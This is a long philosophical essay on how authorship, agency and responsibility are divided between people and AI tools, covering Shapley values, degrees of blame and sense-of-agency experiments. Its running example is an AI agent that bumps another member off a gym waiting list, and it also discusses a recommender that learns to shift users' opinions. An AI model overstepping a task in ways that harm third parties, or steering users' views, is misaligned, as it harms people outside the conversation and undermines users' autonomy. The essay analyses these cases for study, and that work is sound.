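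Language models learn from text that people wrote. According to Barandiaran and Almendros, much of it comes from Wikipedia, free software and millions of conversations on internet forums. In *(Un)stable diffusions*, McKelvey, Redden and colleagues (2024) argue that companies could not have trained large models without public data and public participation, and probably could not have afforded the computing without the excitement about the technology.

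Others did paid work that users never see, such as cleaning data, rating answers and labelling harmful material before a company releases a model. In 2023 the journalist Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* that workers in Kenya earned less than two dollars an hour for labelling violent and sexual text, which OpenAI used to build a filter for ChatGPT. Barandiaran and Almendros call such work an "embodiment of care" because it draws on the workers' social and emotional abilities. In their view, this labour and the energy and raw materials that the computers use are part of what makes a model work, not just the setting in which it operates.

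By Dempster's definitions, a language model is neither autopoietic nor sympoietic. She calls a system "organizationally open" if its pattern comes entirely from outside, and her example is a human-made artefact. A sympoietic system such as a forest has some control over what joins it, because a cactus can't survive there. A language model has no such control over its training text, which its developers select.

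The wider arrangement of writers, companies and models fits her description of a sympoietic system much better. People write, companies train models on the writing, people publish new text with the models' help, and some of that text may end up in the training data for later models. Nobody can say where this arrangement begins or ends, and an addition such as ChatGPT can change how the rest of it works.

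*Technosymbiosis* (Hayles, 2023) proposes symbiosis as a metaphor for the relation between AI and its environment, and argues that machines create meaning too, whether or not a person is involved. The metaphor fits the long run, but during the writing of a single essay, the changes are mostly on the human side. The squid and its bacteria affect each other for as long as they live together, whereas accepting the ending about the bakery changed the writer's essay, and perhaps her habits, but not the model's trained values.

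### The self-made writer

Haraway's criticism of "bounded individualism" and of the belief that humans are exceptional applies to the writer as much as to the model. She thinks biology has made both ideas untenable. She would therefore reject an argument that faults only the model for merely rearranging what other people have written.

The writer did not invent English, the personal essay or the idea that small towns decline without anyone noticing. She learned them from parents, teachers and books. If relying on other people's words prevented anyone from being an author, there would be no authors. To show that the sentence is hers and not the model's, she needs to point to something other than originality. She might say that she remembers the town, that she means the sentence, or that she would be embarrassed if it were false. The argument that nothing makes itself does not affect these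 differences in what she does with borrowed words.

The fact that everyone borrows doesn't show that a particular kind of borrowing is fair, so an AI company cannot reverse the argument either and say that its own borrowing raises no special questions. A student who learns from a forum post and a company that copies millions of posts to build a product both depend on other people's writing. But the company does it on a vastly larger scale and sells the product, and most of the people who wrote the posts had no idea this would happen.

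### Who holds the power

Barandiaran and Almendros give good reasons to think that someone is in charge of the AI industry, although calling it an ecosystem can suggest that it has no central control, like Dempster's forest. They argue that for about forty years after personal computers appeared, a fourteen-year-old hacker could do much the same things with a computer as a large corporation. Running a good language model is still fairly cheap, but very few organisations can afford to train one. Those few decide which texts go into it, what counts as a good answer during later training and how the finished product presents itself to users. The forum writers and Kenyan workers who also helped to make the model decided none of this.

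Replacing people with programs can concentrate power further, because people can refuse. If Bird had asked a receptionist to move him up the waiting list by removing the person at the top, she would probably have said no. Developers can train a model to decline such requests, and many do, but then the developers decide what it declines. A company with a thousand employees needs at least some of them to go along with a bad order, and Barandiaran and Almendros fear that a company that replaces them with programs may not need anyone's cooperation.

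Haraway points out that symbiosis doesn't always benefit both sides, as parasites show. Žukauskaitė thinks this point needs much more development, because some connections are damaging or even deadly, and praising connection in general doesn't help us recognise them. She also finds Haraway's account of how humans should collaborate with other species vague, and in places still tied to human supremacy. Relational autonomy can help here, since its defenders ask what each relationship does to the people in it. With language models, the answer is different for the writer, the company and the worker who labelled the data.

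### Whose welfare counts

If relations make beings what they are, perhaps relations also give them their moral standing. A being has moral standing if its welfare matters for its own sake. A vase has none, although its owner may mind if it breaks. Most philosophers look for a property that gives a being moral standing, such as the capacity to suffer, and then ask which beings have it.

The philosophers Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel argue that a being's moral standing grows out of how people live with it, so robots could acquire standing without first passing a test for consciousness. They point out that philosophers can't agree on which property should confer standing and can't observe anyone else's inner life directly. In practice, they argue, people respond to another being first and only afterwards look for properties that would justify the response. Gunkel develops this relational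 view in *Robot Rights* (2018), drawing on the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who held that the encounter with another comes before any knowledge of what the other is.

A family may mourn its dog and eat pork, although pigs can suffer as dogs can. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel can explain well how the dog came to matter to the family. But many people would say the family is wrong about the pig, and that is hard to make sense of if the pig's standing depends on how people relate to it.

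The British philosopher Steve Torrance makes this kind of objection in a 2014 article. He defends realism, the view that there is a fact about whether a being can suffer or enjoy its life, and that a whole society could get it wrong. People might care for machines that feel nothing while other people go without, or they might mistreat machines that do feel. If moral standing consisted in social relations, neither practice would be based on a mistake. Barandiaran and Almendros cite Torrance to support their own refusal to let convention settle such questions.

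Coeckelbergh and Gunkel can answer that nobody has access to Torrance's fact, and that we have to decide without it how to treat robots. This is a fair point about evidence. A realist can even agree that relationships often provide the best evidence, since someone who lives with an animal is more likely to notice that it is in pain. But noticing pain is different from making it matter, and Torrance seems to be right about that.

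Abeba Birhane and Jelle van Dijk also start from relations, but they reach almost the opposite conclusion from Gunkel's. In "Robot Rights? Let's Talk about Human Welfare Instead" (2020), they argue that robots are artefacts that emerge from human life and mediate it, and therefore not the kind of thing that could have rights. They see the debate as a distraction from biased systems, lost privacy and the exploitation of workers. Their argument is persuasive about present priorities, since we know that the people who label data can suffer. It is weaker as a claim about every possible machine, because something can be a product of human life and still have a welfare, as children do.

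Comparable cases suggest that a hybrid need not have a welfare in addition to those of its parts. A firm can act without feeling anything, and when it goes bankrupt, the losses that matter are those of its employees, owners and customers. Being part of a larger whole does not give something a welfare either. A patient who takes antibiotics kills vast numbers of bacteria, some of which belong to the same holobiont as she does, but people don't weigh those deaths against her recovery, because they don't think bacteria can suffer.

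By the same reasoning, if someone deleted Bird's program, only Bird's loss would count, unless the program could be worse off. If it could, its interests might conflict with his, and calling them one agent would not settle whose interests should come first. The member at the top of the waiting list had no relationship with Bird's program and perhaps none with Bird, yet her welfare counted. A theory that bases moral standing on relations has to explain why.

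## Whether the machine's share in a result can be calculated

Suppose Bird and the companies behind his program agreed to compensate the member who lost her place, and to split the cost according to how much each had contributed to the removal. They would have to agree on who had contributed (the question of edge) and how much (the question of share). Computer scientists and economists have formal methods for both. But someone has to make several decisions before applying them, and those decisions often affect the answer more than the calculation does.

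### A causal test for agents

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent as a system that would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that has set its price to maximise profit passes this test, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to cost. A rock that happens to block a pipe as well as a made-to-measure plug fails the test, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

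The main example is a mouse on ice, in the middle of a row of three squares. It can head left or right, but a quarter of the time it slips and goes the other way. The cheese is on the right nine times out of ten, so the mouse heads right. The experimenters then put the cheese on the left nine times out of ten and give the mouse enough trials to learn this. If it now heads left, it has adapted. Moving the cheese once, after the mouse had chosen, wouldn't test this, because the mouse couldn't have known. The experimenters can also test what the mouse wants. If it were equally likely to get cheese wherever it ended up, a mouse that wanted only cheese would stop responding to changes in the ice.

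A thermostat alone fails Kenton and colleagues' test for agency. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its designers together pass. The researchers conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. They also conclude that for most systems trained by reinforcement learning, the training process is an agent but the finished policy generally isn't, because it no longer changes.

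By that reasoning, the model in Bird's program should fail too, since its trained parameters stay fixed. But its behaviour on an errand also depends on what it reads. A researcher could run the errand on a copy of the booking system in which removing the first person sends the user to the back of the list, and explain this in the software's instructions. A capable model would probably then not remove the first person. The program still fails if its policy is the fixed computation that turns text into more text, since only the input has changed, but it passes if its policy is its way of handling the errand.

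Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, avoid a yes-or-no answer by turning the test into three conditions that a system can meet to different degrees:

| | How it chooses actions | What it represents about outcomes | How it adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Reacts to the current temperature | Nothing | It doesn't |
| Language model | Uses the conversation so far | Correlations between prompts and responses | Uses the context |
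| Human | Draws on flexible knowledge and beliefs | What would have happened otherwise | Reflects on and changes how they learn |

The middle row describes a model that answers prompts. Bird's program could also try a command on the booking system and read the result. This is closer to what Miehling and colleagues call intervention, a level between correlation and imagining alternatives. They call the whole capacity "functional agency" and require only that a system find its own means to a goal. A program could therefore score well without having the norms of its own that enactivists require.

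The causal test has a problem when a human and a machine share a goal. Kenton and colleagues consider a robot that helps a person whose preferences it can only infer from what she does. Both aim to satisfy those preferences, and the procedure assigns all their decisions to a single agent. Kenton and colleagues treat this as a mistake, though someone who thinks that human and machine form one agent might welcome it. The procedure tells agents apart by their goals, so it cannot separate two that share one. For the same reason, it could merge two strangers who want the same candidate to win an election. In the gym booking, by contrast, the goals apparently diverged, because Bird did not want to push anyone out. The test could therefore separate the two in that case, but it would be odd for a helper to count as a separate agent only when it fails to help.

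The causal test is more useful for detecting one kind of influence across the boundary. Kenton and colleagues discuss a content recommender whose developers train it on predicted clicks from a model of the user, not real clicks. The developers hope this gives the system no reason to change the user's opinions. But if they built the user model from past clicks, a difference in how people react to recommendations would change the predictions, and therefore the system's policy. By the causal test, the system would then be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way. A researcher could look for the same pattern in the AI glasses that whisper the name of a wine.

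### Agency relative to a frame

Kenton and colleagues admit that their procedure can identify different agents depending on which variables the researcher includes. In one common design for learning programs, one part chooses actions and another estimates how good they will be. A researcher who models every variable finds two agents, one following the estimates and one trying to make them accurate, while a researcher who leaves out the estimates finds a single agent seeking reward. Kenton and colleagues accept both descriptions as accurate.

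Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this is true of agency in general. They start from Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions, treating adaptation as a separate fourth one, and claim that an observer has to make a choice before applying any of them:

- Boundary. Bateson's puzzle about the stick also occurred to Niels Bohr, who noted that a stick can belong to the person or to the surroundings, depending on the activity. A programmer can likewise count a random-number generator as part of a learning program or as part of its environment, and the program's best policy may differ accordingly.
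- Source of action. A wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it did not knock itself over, but whether a causal model contains an agent can depend on the variables someone chose for it.
- Goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees behaves as if it wanted 20 degrees, and a rock behaves as if it wanted to persuade everyone that it is a rock. We need some principle to rule such goals out.
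- Adaptation. A program with a fixed rule still gives different outputs for different inputs. Someone has to decide whether that is enough, as with Bird's program.

They call these choices arbitrary, but also ask how to make them well. One option comes from Dennett, who thought we should treat something as an agent when doing so helps us predict it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) uses this idea to give a numerical score for how goal-directed a system's behaviour is. A researcher must first supply a goal, a range of possible goals or a set of variables the goal might concern. Bird's program might score highly for "move Bird up" and close to zero for "let everyone keep their place".

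A quantity can depend on a frame without being a matter of opinion. A train passenger, for example, is still relative to her seat and moving fast relative to the track, and physicists have exact rules for converting her speed in one frame into her speed in the other. But Abel and colleagues have no such rules for agency, and they say that a precise definition of a frame and a formal proof are still to come.

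Their case is weakest on boundaries, because enactivists require a system to produce its own boundary, as a bacterium does with its membrane. It is stronger on the source of action, where Barandiaran and colleagues had already conceded that the modeller makes a choice. It is also stronger for language models, which don't produce a boundary of their own.

### Whether statistics can find a real border

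Some researchers hope to find boundaries in the statistics of a system instead of choosing them. They use the Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates two others. *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes* (2021) divides the world into internal states *μ*, external states *η* and blanket states *b*. The blanket condition is

$$p(\mu,\eta\mid b)=p(\mu\mid b)\,p(\eta\mid b)$$

Once we know the state of the blanket, learning about the outside gives us no further information about the inside. A cell membrane is the usual example. If we knew everything about the membrane at a given moment, knowing the amount of sugar outside the cell would not help us work out the state of the cell's interior at that moment.

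The neuroscientist Karl Friston made Markov blankets central to his free energy principle, a theory of how living and other systems hold together. Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues objected that the term covers two different things. "Pearl blankets", named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, are features of a researcher's model. "Friston blankets" are supposed to be borders in the world, such as skin. Finding a Pearl blanket in a model doesn't show that a border exists in the world.

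*A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022), a reply to Bruineberg and colleagues, supports the distinction but argues that the gap is smaller. Researchers can add to their model whatever matters for a particular kind of border, such as self-producing processes for a biological one. That seems reasonable, but then much of the explanation comes from self-production, which enactivists had already appealed to without the statistics.

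Friston's theory also faces technical doubts. It assumes that, under some conditions, a blanket arises where inside and outside have no direct physical connection. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) examines two standard models of systems away from equilibrium, as living things are, and finds that the lack of a direct connection does not guarantee a blanket. A blanket also seems to consist of fixed parts, while a flame or an animal constantly replaces its material. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) answers this with a method for finding blankets that move and exchange material with their surroundings.

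*Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) suggests that researchers could use blankets to find boundaries between people and computers, and notes that a new tool changes what its user can sense and do. The text on the screen of the writer's word processor is a fairly clear blanket between her and the model. The model receives only this text, so once we know the text, knowing her memories of the town wouldn't help us predict what the model will suggest. Similarly, the model's internal numbers affect her only through the words she sees. But two people who write each other letters have the same kind of blanket between them, and so would two chatbots, so finding a blanket doesn't show whether there is an agent on either side. It also doesn't help us divide the essay between the writer and the model, because the ending about the bakery is part of the text and therefore lies on the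 border between them.

### The Shapley value

The best-known way to divide a joint result comes from the American mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who published it in 1953. Imagine that the contributors join one at a time, and note how much each adds on joining. Then average over every order in which they could have joined:

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\left[V(S_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\})-V(S_i^{\pi})\right]$$

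Here *n* is the number of contributors, *π* is one of the possible orders, *S* is the group that joined before contributor *i*, and *V* is what a group can achieve. As *What Is a Skill Worth?* (2026) explains, no other method meets all four of these conditions. The shares add up to the whole. Contributors who always add the same amount get the same share. A contributor who never adds anything gets nothing. If we combine two separate projects, each contributor's share is the sum of their shares in each.

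Suppose an editor gives a text 40 points if the person writes it alone, 50 if the machine writes it alone and 100 if they write it together. If the person joins first, she adds 40 and the machine adds 60. If the machine joins first, each adds 50. Averaging the two orders gives the person 45 points and the machine 55.

A language model writes nothing until somebody prompts it, so the figure of 50 depends on someone having typed at least "Write an essay about a small town". If we count that instruction as her work, the machine alone produces a blank page, worth 0. She then adds 40 if she joins first and 100 if she joins second, so her share rises to 70 and the machine's falls to 30, although the work itself hasn't changed.

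We could also account for the machine's need for a prompt by ruling out the order in which it goes first, instead of changing what it is worth alone. Mathematicians have studied averages that give some orders more weight than others, and *What Is a Skill Worth?* uses one for skills that build on each other. If the person always goes first, she gets 40 and the machine gets 60. Accounting for this need can therefore raise the person's share from 45 to 70 or lower it to 40, depending on which method we use.

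We also have to decide whom to include. Suppose we return to the case where the machine alone is worth 50 and add the people who wrote its training text. The machine contributes nothing without them, and they contribute to this essay only through the machine. Three contributors can join in six orders. The person adds 50 in the two orders where she comes last and 40 in the other four, for an average of 43.3. The machine adds 60 in the two orders where it comes last, 50 in the one where it comes after the writers but before the person, and nothing in the other three, for an average of 28.3. The writers also get 28.3, by the same reasoning. Including them cuts the machine's share by nearly half and the person's by less than two points.

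This seems unfair to the machine, since the person also learned to write from other people's texts. If she too would contribute nothing without those texts, her share falls to 23.3 and the earlier writers get 48.3, the largest share. So a defender of human authorship who gains by counting the people who wrote the training text loses that gain if she also counts the people who wrote what the person read.

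| Assumption | Person | Machine | Earlier writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine alone is worth 50 | 45 | 55 | Left out |
| The machine alone is worth 0 | 70 | 30 | Left out |
| The person always joins first | 40 | 60 | Left out |
| The machine depends on earlier writers | 43.3 | 28.3 | 28.3 |
| The machine and the person both depend on them | 23.3 | 28.3 | 48.3 |

A simpler method is to remove each contributor in turn and see how much is lost. Without the machine, the text's value drops from 100 to 40, and without the person it drops to 50. These losses of 60 and 50 add up to 110, more than the text is worth, because 10 of the points require both contributors and are counted twice. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) still uses removal to approximate Shapley values when training groups of AI agents, since it is much easier than testing every combination. But it instead gives the planning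 agent a chosen multiple of the worker agents' average positive credit. If we divided credit for the gym booking this way, with Bird as the planner, his share would depend on a number somebody had picked.

Researchers who explain the predictions of AI systems have dealt with the problem of baselines for years. They use Shapley values to work out, for example, how much an applicant's income affected a loan decision. To find what the system would predict without the income, they have to replace it with another value, such as zero or the average income. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) reports that this choice strongly affects the results and that the criteria for making it can be unclear. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) adds that such data rarely has a neutral reference point.

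Shapley proved that there is only one fair division, in his sense, once we know what each group would achieve, but he did not show how to find that out. Shapley values can be set up in different ways to explain a model, and Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) conclude in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that these differences make the uniqueness proof meaningless in this field. Some versions give credit to inputs that the system never uses. They defend one version with its own uniqueness proof, but it still needs a baseline.

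### Two approvals

Shapley values also don't capture a difference that matters for responsibility. Suppose a person and a program each approve a payment. In one company the payment needs both approvals, and in another either is enough. Each has a Shapley value of one half in both companies. But in the first company either of them could have stopped the payment alone, and in the second neither could.

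Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a degree of responsibility that reflects this difference. They count the smallest number of other things, *k*, that would have to change before the outcome depended on a given contributor, whose degree of responsibility is then

$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

When the payment needs both approvals, it depends on each, so *k* is 0 and each has degree 1. When either is enough, one approval would have to be removed before the payment depended on the other, so *k* is 1 and each has degree one half. In Chockler and Halpern's example, a candidate wins by eleven votes to none. Five other people would have to switch sides before any one vote became decisive, so each voter has degree one sixth. If the candidate wins by six votes to five, each of the six voters who chose the winner has degree 1.

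| | Payment needs both approvals | Either approval is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | ½ each | ½ each |
| Loss from removing one | The whole payment, for each | Nothing, for each |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 each | ½ each |

Degrees of responsibility do not have to add up to 1, so they aren't shares. This fits the gym booking, where no necessary condition seemed larger than another. If the removal needed all three things Kay named, each has degree 1, but those degrees can't be used to split a bill.

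The calculated degree of responsibility still depends on how we model the case. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. In a simple model that records only who threw, her degree of responsibility is 1/2, because the bottle would have broken anyway. In a more detailed model that also records whose rock hit, it can be 1.

Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as the degree of responsibility that someone should have expected before acting, given what they knew. In a firing squad of ten where only one rifle has a live bullet and nobody knows which, the person who fired the bullet has responsibility 1 and the others 0, but all ten have blame of one tenth. If Bird had no idea that the program could remove anyone, his degree of blame is 0 by this measure. Chockler and Halpern also allow the calculation to use what someone ought to have known, which would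 raise Bird's degree of blame. They deliberately leave out intentions and alternative actions, so they don't offer these figures as judgments of moral responsibility.

### Which views can accept the numbers

These formulas fit most easily with functionalism, because functionalists already count the person and the program as two agents. But the formulas don't support functionalism, since a contributor doesn't have to be an agent. A farmer, for example, can estimate how much of her harvest she owes to her tractor. Someone who believes that only humans act could agree that the machine's share of the text is 55 and still deny that it has any share in the authorship.

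Those who see the human and the AI as a single agent, whether an extended person or a joint agent, can accept the numbers as facts about that agent's parts. We could estimate how much Inga's memory and eyesight each helped her reach the museum and still regard her as one person.

Barad has more reason to object, because the scores of 40 and 50 describe the person and the machine each working alone, while in Barad's view separate things emerge only within relations. A more modest version of this objection seems right even if Barad is wrong about that. A writer who has used a language model for years may write differently than she would have if she had never used one. "The person alone" could then mean the writer today without the software, or the writer she would have become if she had never used it, and the two might deserve different scores. Suchman could treat any such calculation as another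 cut between person and machine, and ask whoever made it to take responsibility for the baseline they chose.

### Measuring contributions to real work

Most attempts to measure human contributions look at the finished text or the record of how people wrote it, and leave aside what would have happened otherwise. *NIRVANA* (2026), a dataset on students who wrote essays with ChatGPT, includes two such measures. The Human Contribution Ratio is the proportion of words in the final essay that the student wrote. The Human Edit Ratio is the student's share of all additions and deletions. It counts every deletion as the student's, because deciding what to cut is also work.

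The two measures can differ a good deal. If a student pastes in 300 words from ChatGPT, deletes 200 of them and adds 50 of her own, she has written a third of the final essay but made 250 of the 550 changes, or about 45 per cent. By either measure, many of the real students edited substantially, while a smaller group relied heavily on ChatGPT and contributed little. Neither measure deals well with a writer who reads the ending about the bakery and decides to write about the school instead. If the software never inserts the rejected words, she gets full credit, although the model influenced what she wrote.

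Longer units allow different comparisons. In *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026), climate experts revised a draft written by an AI assistant. The paper measured the fraction of the draft's sentences whose content survived and the fraction of the final text that was new human work. Both fractions can be considerable, as they were here. If experts keep nine of ten drafted sentences and add nine of their own, one could accurately report either that they kept 90 per cent of the draft or that they wrote half of the final text.

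People contribute more than text. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) concerns audio description, the narration that tells blind viewers what is on screen. A describer may keep the AI system's words but move them so they no longer overlap with the dialogue, or replace the synthetic voice with her own. The study's index therefore covers wording, timing, playback and voice.

Another approach is to ask the people involved. For *Investigating Agency of LLMs in Human-AI Collaboration Tasks* (2023), Sharma, Rao and colleagues had pairs of interior designers chat online to agree on a chair for a room. Each designer then said which features came mainly from them, which from the other designer and which from both. In the 83 conversations, designers who expressed clear preferences tended to have more influence. The collaborators were all human, so the results don't show how people share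 decisions with machines. But the method is attractive because it credits each feature, such as the legs or the colour, separately and doesn't require a single total, although it relies on people knowing what they contributed.

Teachers and publishers often want that total. *Measuring Human Involvement in AI-Generated Text* (2025) describes a system that would give an examiner a percentage for the human involvement in an essay. *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (2024) proposes a definition based on information theory:

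$$\phi=\frac{I(x,y)}{I(y)}$$

The denominator, *I(y)*, measures how improbable the finished text *y* is under a language model. The numerator measures how much that figure falls when the model is also given the person's input, *x*. If the figure is 100 without the input and 40 with it, the difference is 60, so the person's contribution is 60 per cent. The calculated contribution falls as the person supplies less, from a full draft to a summary, a title and then only a subject. It matched 96 per cent of people's judgements about which of two texts had more human input.

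Amin, Lu and Yin (2026), in *Likelihood Is Not Authorship*, found a simple way to inflate the score for human contribution. They gave a model the title of a news article and asked it to include eight random codes, such as PX-7A9-A11. Such codes are almost impossible to predict without the prompt and easy to predict with it, so they count as a large human contribution. In one comparison, the codes raised the score by 20 points, more than the 17-point difference between prompting with a title and prompting with a summary. The effect also depends on how much of the prompt the evaluator sees. Articles by one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored an average of 85 per cent human when the evaluator had the whole prompt and 15 per cent when the evaluator's copy left out the codes.

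Amin and colleagues think the score is flawed because it credits the person for any information they supply, even random codes. Such codes are easy to spot in a news story, and the subtler tricks the researchers tried had little or no effect, so the attack may not be a serious practical threat. The more important finding is that the earlier checks could not have exposed the flaw. Someone who supplies a summary instead of a title gives the model both more information and more of the article's substance, so those checks could not show which of the two the score measured.

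Amin and colleagues also identify a problem that no improvement to the score would solve. Suppose the record shows a detailed prompt followed by an article. The person may have thought of everything in the prompt, or she may have pasted it from another chatbot. If she contributed 80 per cent in the first case and nothing in the second, any method that uses only the record must give both cases the same number, which will be wrong by at least 40 percentage points in one of them. With a better model, we could estimate which history is more common, but not determine which one occurred. Revision histories and reliable logs would help, although Amin and colleagues point out that these do not show how valuable each contribution was.

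### Choosing a baseline

Experiments could supply some of the missing numbers. Researchers could give many people the same writing task, let half of them use a model, and have readers rate the texts without knowing which were which. This would give an average score for people alone and another for people with the model, but researchers still would not know what a particular writer would have written on a particular occasion without the model's suggestions. They could also have the model write alone, but they would have to decide how detailed its prompt should be and whether the prompt counts as somebody's contribution.

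The right baseline for measuring the machine's share depends on why someone wants to know it. An employer deciding whether to pay for the software should compare her staff's work with and without it. If she is choosing between two models that write equally well, she should compare them with each other, and by that measure neither adds anything. A teacher who wants to know what a student has learned needs only the score the student gets working alone, and doesn't have to divide credit for the essay between the student and the machine.

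For harms, people often take normal behaviour as the baseline. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, refines his account of causation because judgements about what is normal affect what people call a cause. People on a waiting list normally keep their places until someone drops out, so the program's removal of the first member stands out more than the weakness in the booking software, which was probably there all along. But a security engineer might reply that booking software normally stops customers from removing each other, so the weakness is abnormal too. "Normal" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. Better records might show how often booking systems have such weaknesses, but not what the supplier ought to have prevented.

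## Whether people can tell their own part from the machine's

The interior designers in Sharma and colleagues' work could say which features of a chair came from them only if they knew. The view that a human agent extends through the machine also requires people to know their own part, because it lets a person's endorsement decide whose sentence it is. Midtended agency requires this too, because the person must keep some sense of authorship. Psychologists call the experience of being the one doing something the sense of agency, and it can be mistaken.

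Experiments suggest that people misjudge how much of a result the machine produced, change under its influence without noticing, and behave differently when they can hand an act over to it. These problems can occur separately. The writer might later remember the bakery ending as her own phrase even if the model never changed her view of her home town, or she might remember exactly which words it supplied without noticing that it had changed her view. And someone who sets a program to make as much money as possible may know that the program will do the lying.

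### Asking people, and timing them

The simplest way to measure people's sense of agency is to ask them, and *Apparent mental causation* (Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley, 1999) describes an experiment that made their answers less accurate. Two people moved a cursor together over a screen of small pictures, with their hands on the same board. One of them secretly worked for the experimenters and sometimes forced the cursor to stop on a particular picture, such as a swan. The participant was more inclined to say that she had meant to stop there if she had heard the word "swan" through headphones a few seconds before the stop than if she had heard it half a minute before or just afterwards. Wegner concluded that people infer that they caused an action partly from having had a matching thought just before it. The study was small, but a writer using a predictive model is in a similar position,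 because the words on the screen often match a thought she was about to have.

People also make the opposite mistake, attributing their own actions to someone else. In facilitated communication, a disabled person who cannot speak types while a helper supports their hand. When researchers in the 1990s showed the two of them different pictures, the typed word matched what the helper had seen. The helpers sincerely believed they were only steadying a hand.

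Other psychologists have looked for a sign of the sense of agency that doesn't rely on asking people whether they feel it. In *Voluntary action and conscious awareness* (2002), Patrick Haggard, Sam Clark and Jeri Kalogeras had people press a key that produced a tone a quarter of a second later. Participants watched a hand sweep round a clock face and said where it had been when they pressed the key or when they heard the tone. Compared with trials in which only one of these events happened, they placed the key press about 15 milliseconds later and the tone about 46 milliseconds earlier. When a magnetic pulse to the brain made the finger twitch instead, the perceived times of the twitch and the tone moved apart. Psychologists call the apparent shortening of the gap between a voluntary act and its effect intentional binding, and many use it as an indirect measure of the sense of agency.

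There are good reasons to doubt that binding measures the sense of agency. Marc Buehner (2012), in *Understanding the past, predicting the future*, found that people also judge the interval between a button press and its effect to be shorter when a machine presses the button. Binding may therefore reflect the belief that one event caused another, regardless of who or what caused it. John Dewey and Günther Knoblich (2014), in *Do implicit and explicit measures of the sense of agency measure the same thing?*, found that people with stronger binding did not report more agency.

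Even a perfect measure of this kind would reveal little about the accepted sentence. Binding would probably be strong, because the writer pressed a key and the grey words turned black. But that concerns her agency in accepting the sentence, which nobody disputes. A quarter of a second is too short an interval to show who composed it.

### Help that feels like one's own doing

Binding may still be useful for comparing degrees of assistance within one task, where the results make sense. Bruno Berberian and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, had people supervise a simulated aircraft with different autopilot settings. As the autopilot did more, both binding and participants' reported sense of control weakened. David Coyle and colleagues (2012), in *I did that!*, had a computer help people move a pointer onto a target. Binding stayed intact up to a certain level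 of help and declined beyond it. A machine can apparently do some of the work before its user feels any loss of control.

Brain–computer interfaces let people act without moving. In *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions*, by Nathan Evans and colleagues (2015), people controlled a display through decoded brain activity. The researchers sometimes altered the display so that it no longer matched the decoded signal, which usually reduced the sense of agency. But when a person was controlling the interface badly and the alteration corrected the result, the sense of agency could be high, and could grow with the size of the correction.

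People's sense of authorship seems to depend more on whether the result fits what they wanted than on who produced it. This is a problem for midtended agency, because a model that guesses well will preserve a writer's sense of authorship while doing more of the writing. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo partly expected this, since the player in their smart racket example feels that her game is flowing. We also can't use this feeling to tell whether a tool extends a person or replaces part of what she does.

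Telling one's own part from the machine's is even harder from memory. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Tim Zindulka and colleagues (2025) had 184 people come up with ideas and develop them, sometimes alone and sometimes with a chatbot. A week later, participants were worse at identifying the source of an idea or a text if they had used the chatbot, and worst when only one of the two was their own. The question of how much each contributed arises in this kind of mixed work. The finding isn't evidence against a boundary, though, because participants could only be wrong if there was a fact about where the ideas had come from.

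### Signing a machine's postcard

People can also put their own name to a text they know a machine wrote. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) had 30 people each post four postcards online from an imaginary trip to New York. Participants wrote one card themselves, and GPT-3 wrote the other three. They could change up to 30 words of one GPT-3 card, chose another from a set of three, and had to accept the last unchanged. They typed an author's name for each card and later marked, on a line from "me" to "AI", who the text should belong to.

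On average, participants placed all three machine-written cards towards the AI's end of the line, but for each card, only six or seven of the 30 named the AI as an author. Being able to edit made participants feel more in control, but their sense of ownership did not differ reliably across the three cards. Choosing a favourite card is a weak form of endorsement, and it seems to have added little to that sense of ownership, though a sample of 30 could easily miss a small effect.

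In a larger study, Draxler and colleagues gave 96 people a form with a menu of possible authors that included the AI, and 71 of them named the AI. That is about three quarters, compared with about a fifth in the smaller study. The two studies differed in other ways, but the size of the gap suggests that the form accounted for much of the difference. This fits Suchman's account, in which practices such as filling in a form separate persons from machines. The form changed whom people declared as the author, but there is no sign that it changed anyone's belief about who had written the card.

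The same 96 people also received a card that they believed was by a human ghostwriter called Sasha, though GPT-3 had written it too. They felt slightly more ownership of the text when they thought an AI had written it. 79 of them credited the human, only eight more than credited the AI. Draxler and colleagues conclude that people credit machines less readily than humans, but I would not rely much on this result, because the difference is small and the test statistic they report is larger than those counts could produce.

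Participants who signed the card therefore knew who had written it. Someone who signs a machine's postcard treats it as her message, as people do when they sign a birthday card with a printed verse. Some participants called the AI a tool, and one expected readers to take offence if they learned that the sender couldn't be bothered to write. This supports treating ownership of a text separately from each party's share of the writing, because participants gave different answers about the two.

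People can notice when a text stops sounding like them. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) found that heavy users of a language model were more likely to say that their essay was less creative and not in their voice. Heavy use was also associated with nearly 70 per cent more essays that took no side on the question. A writer who notices that her voice is missing can tell that something else shaped the essay, even if she can't say how much.

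### A chatbot with hidden instructions

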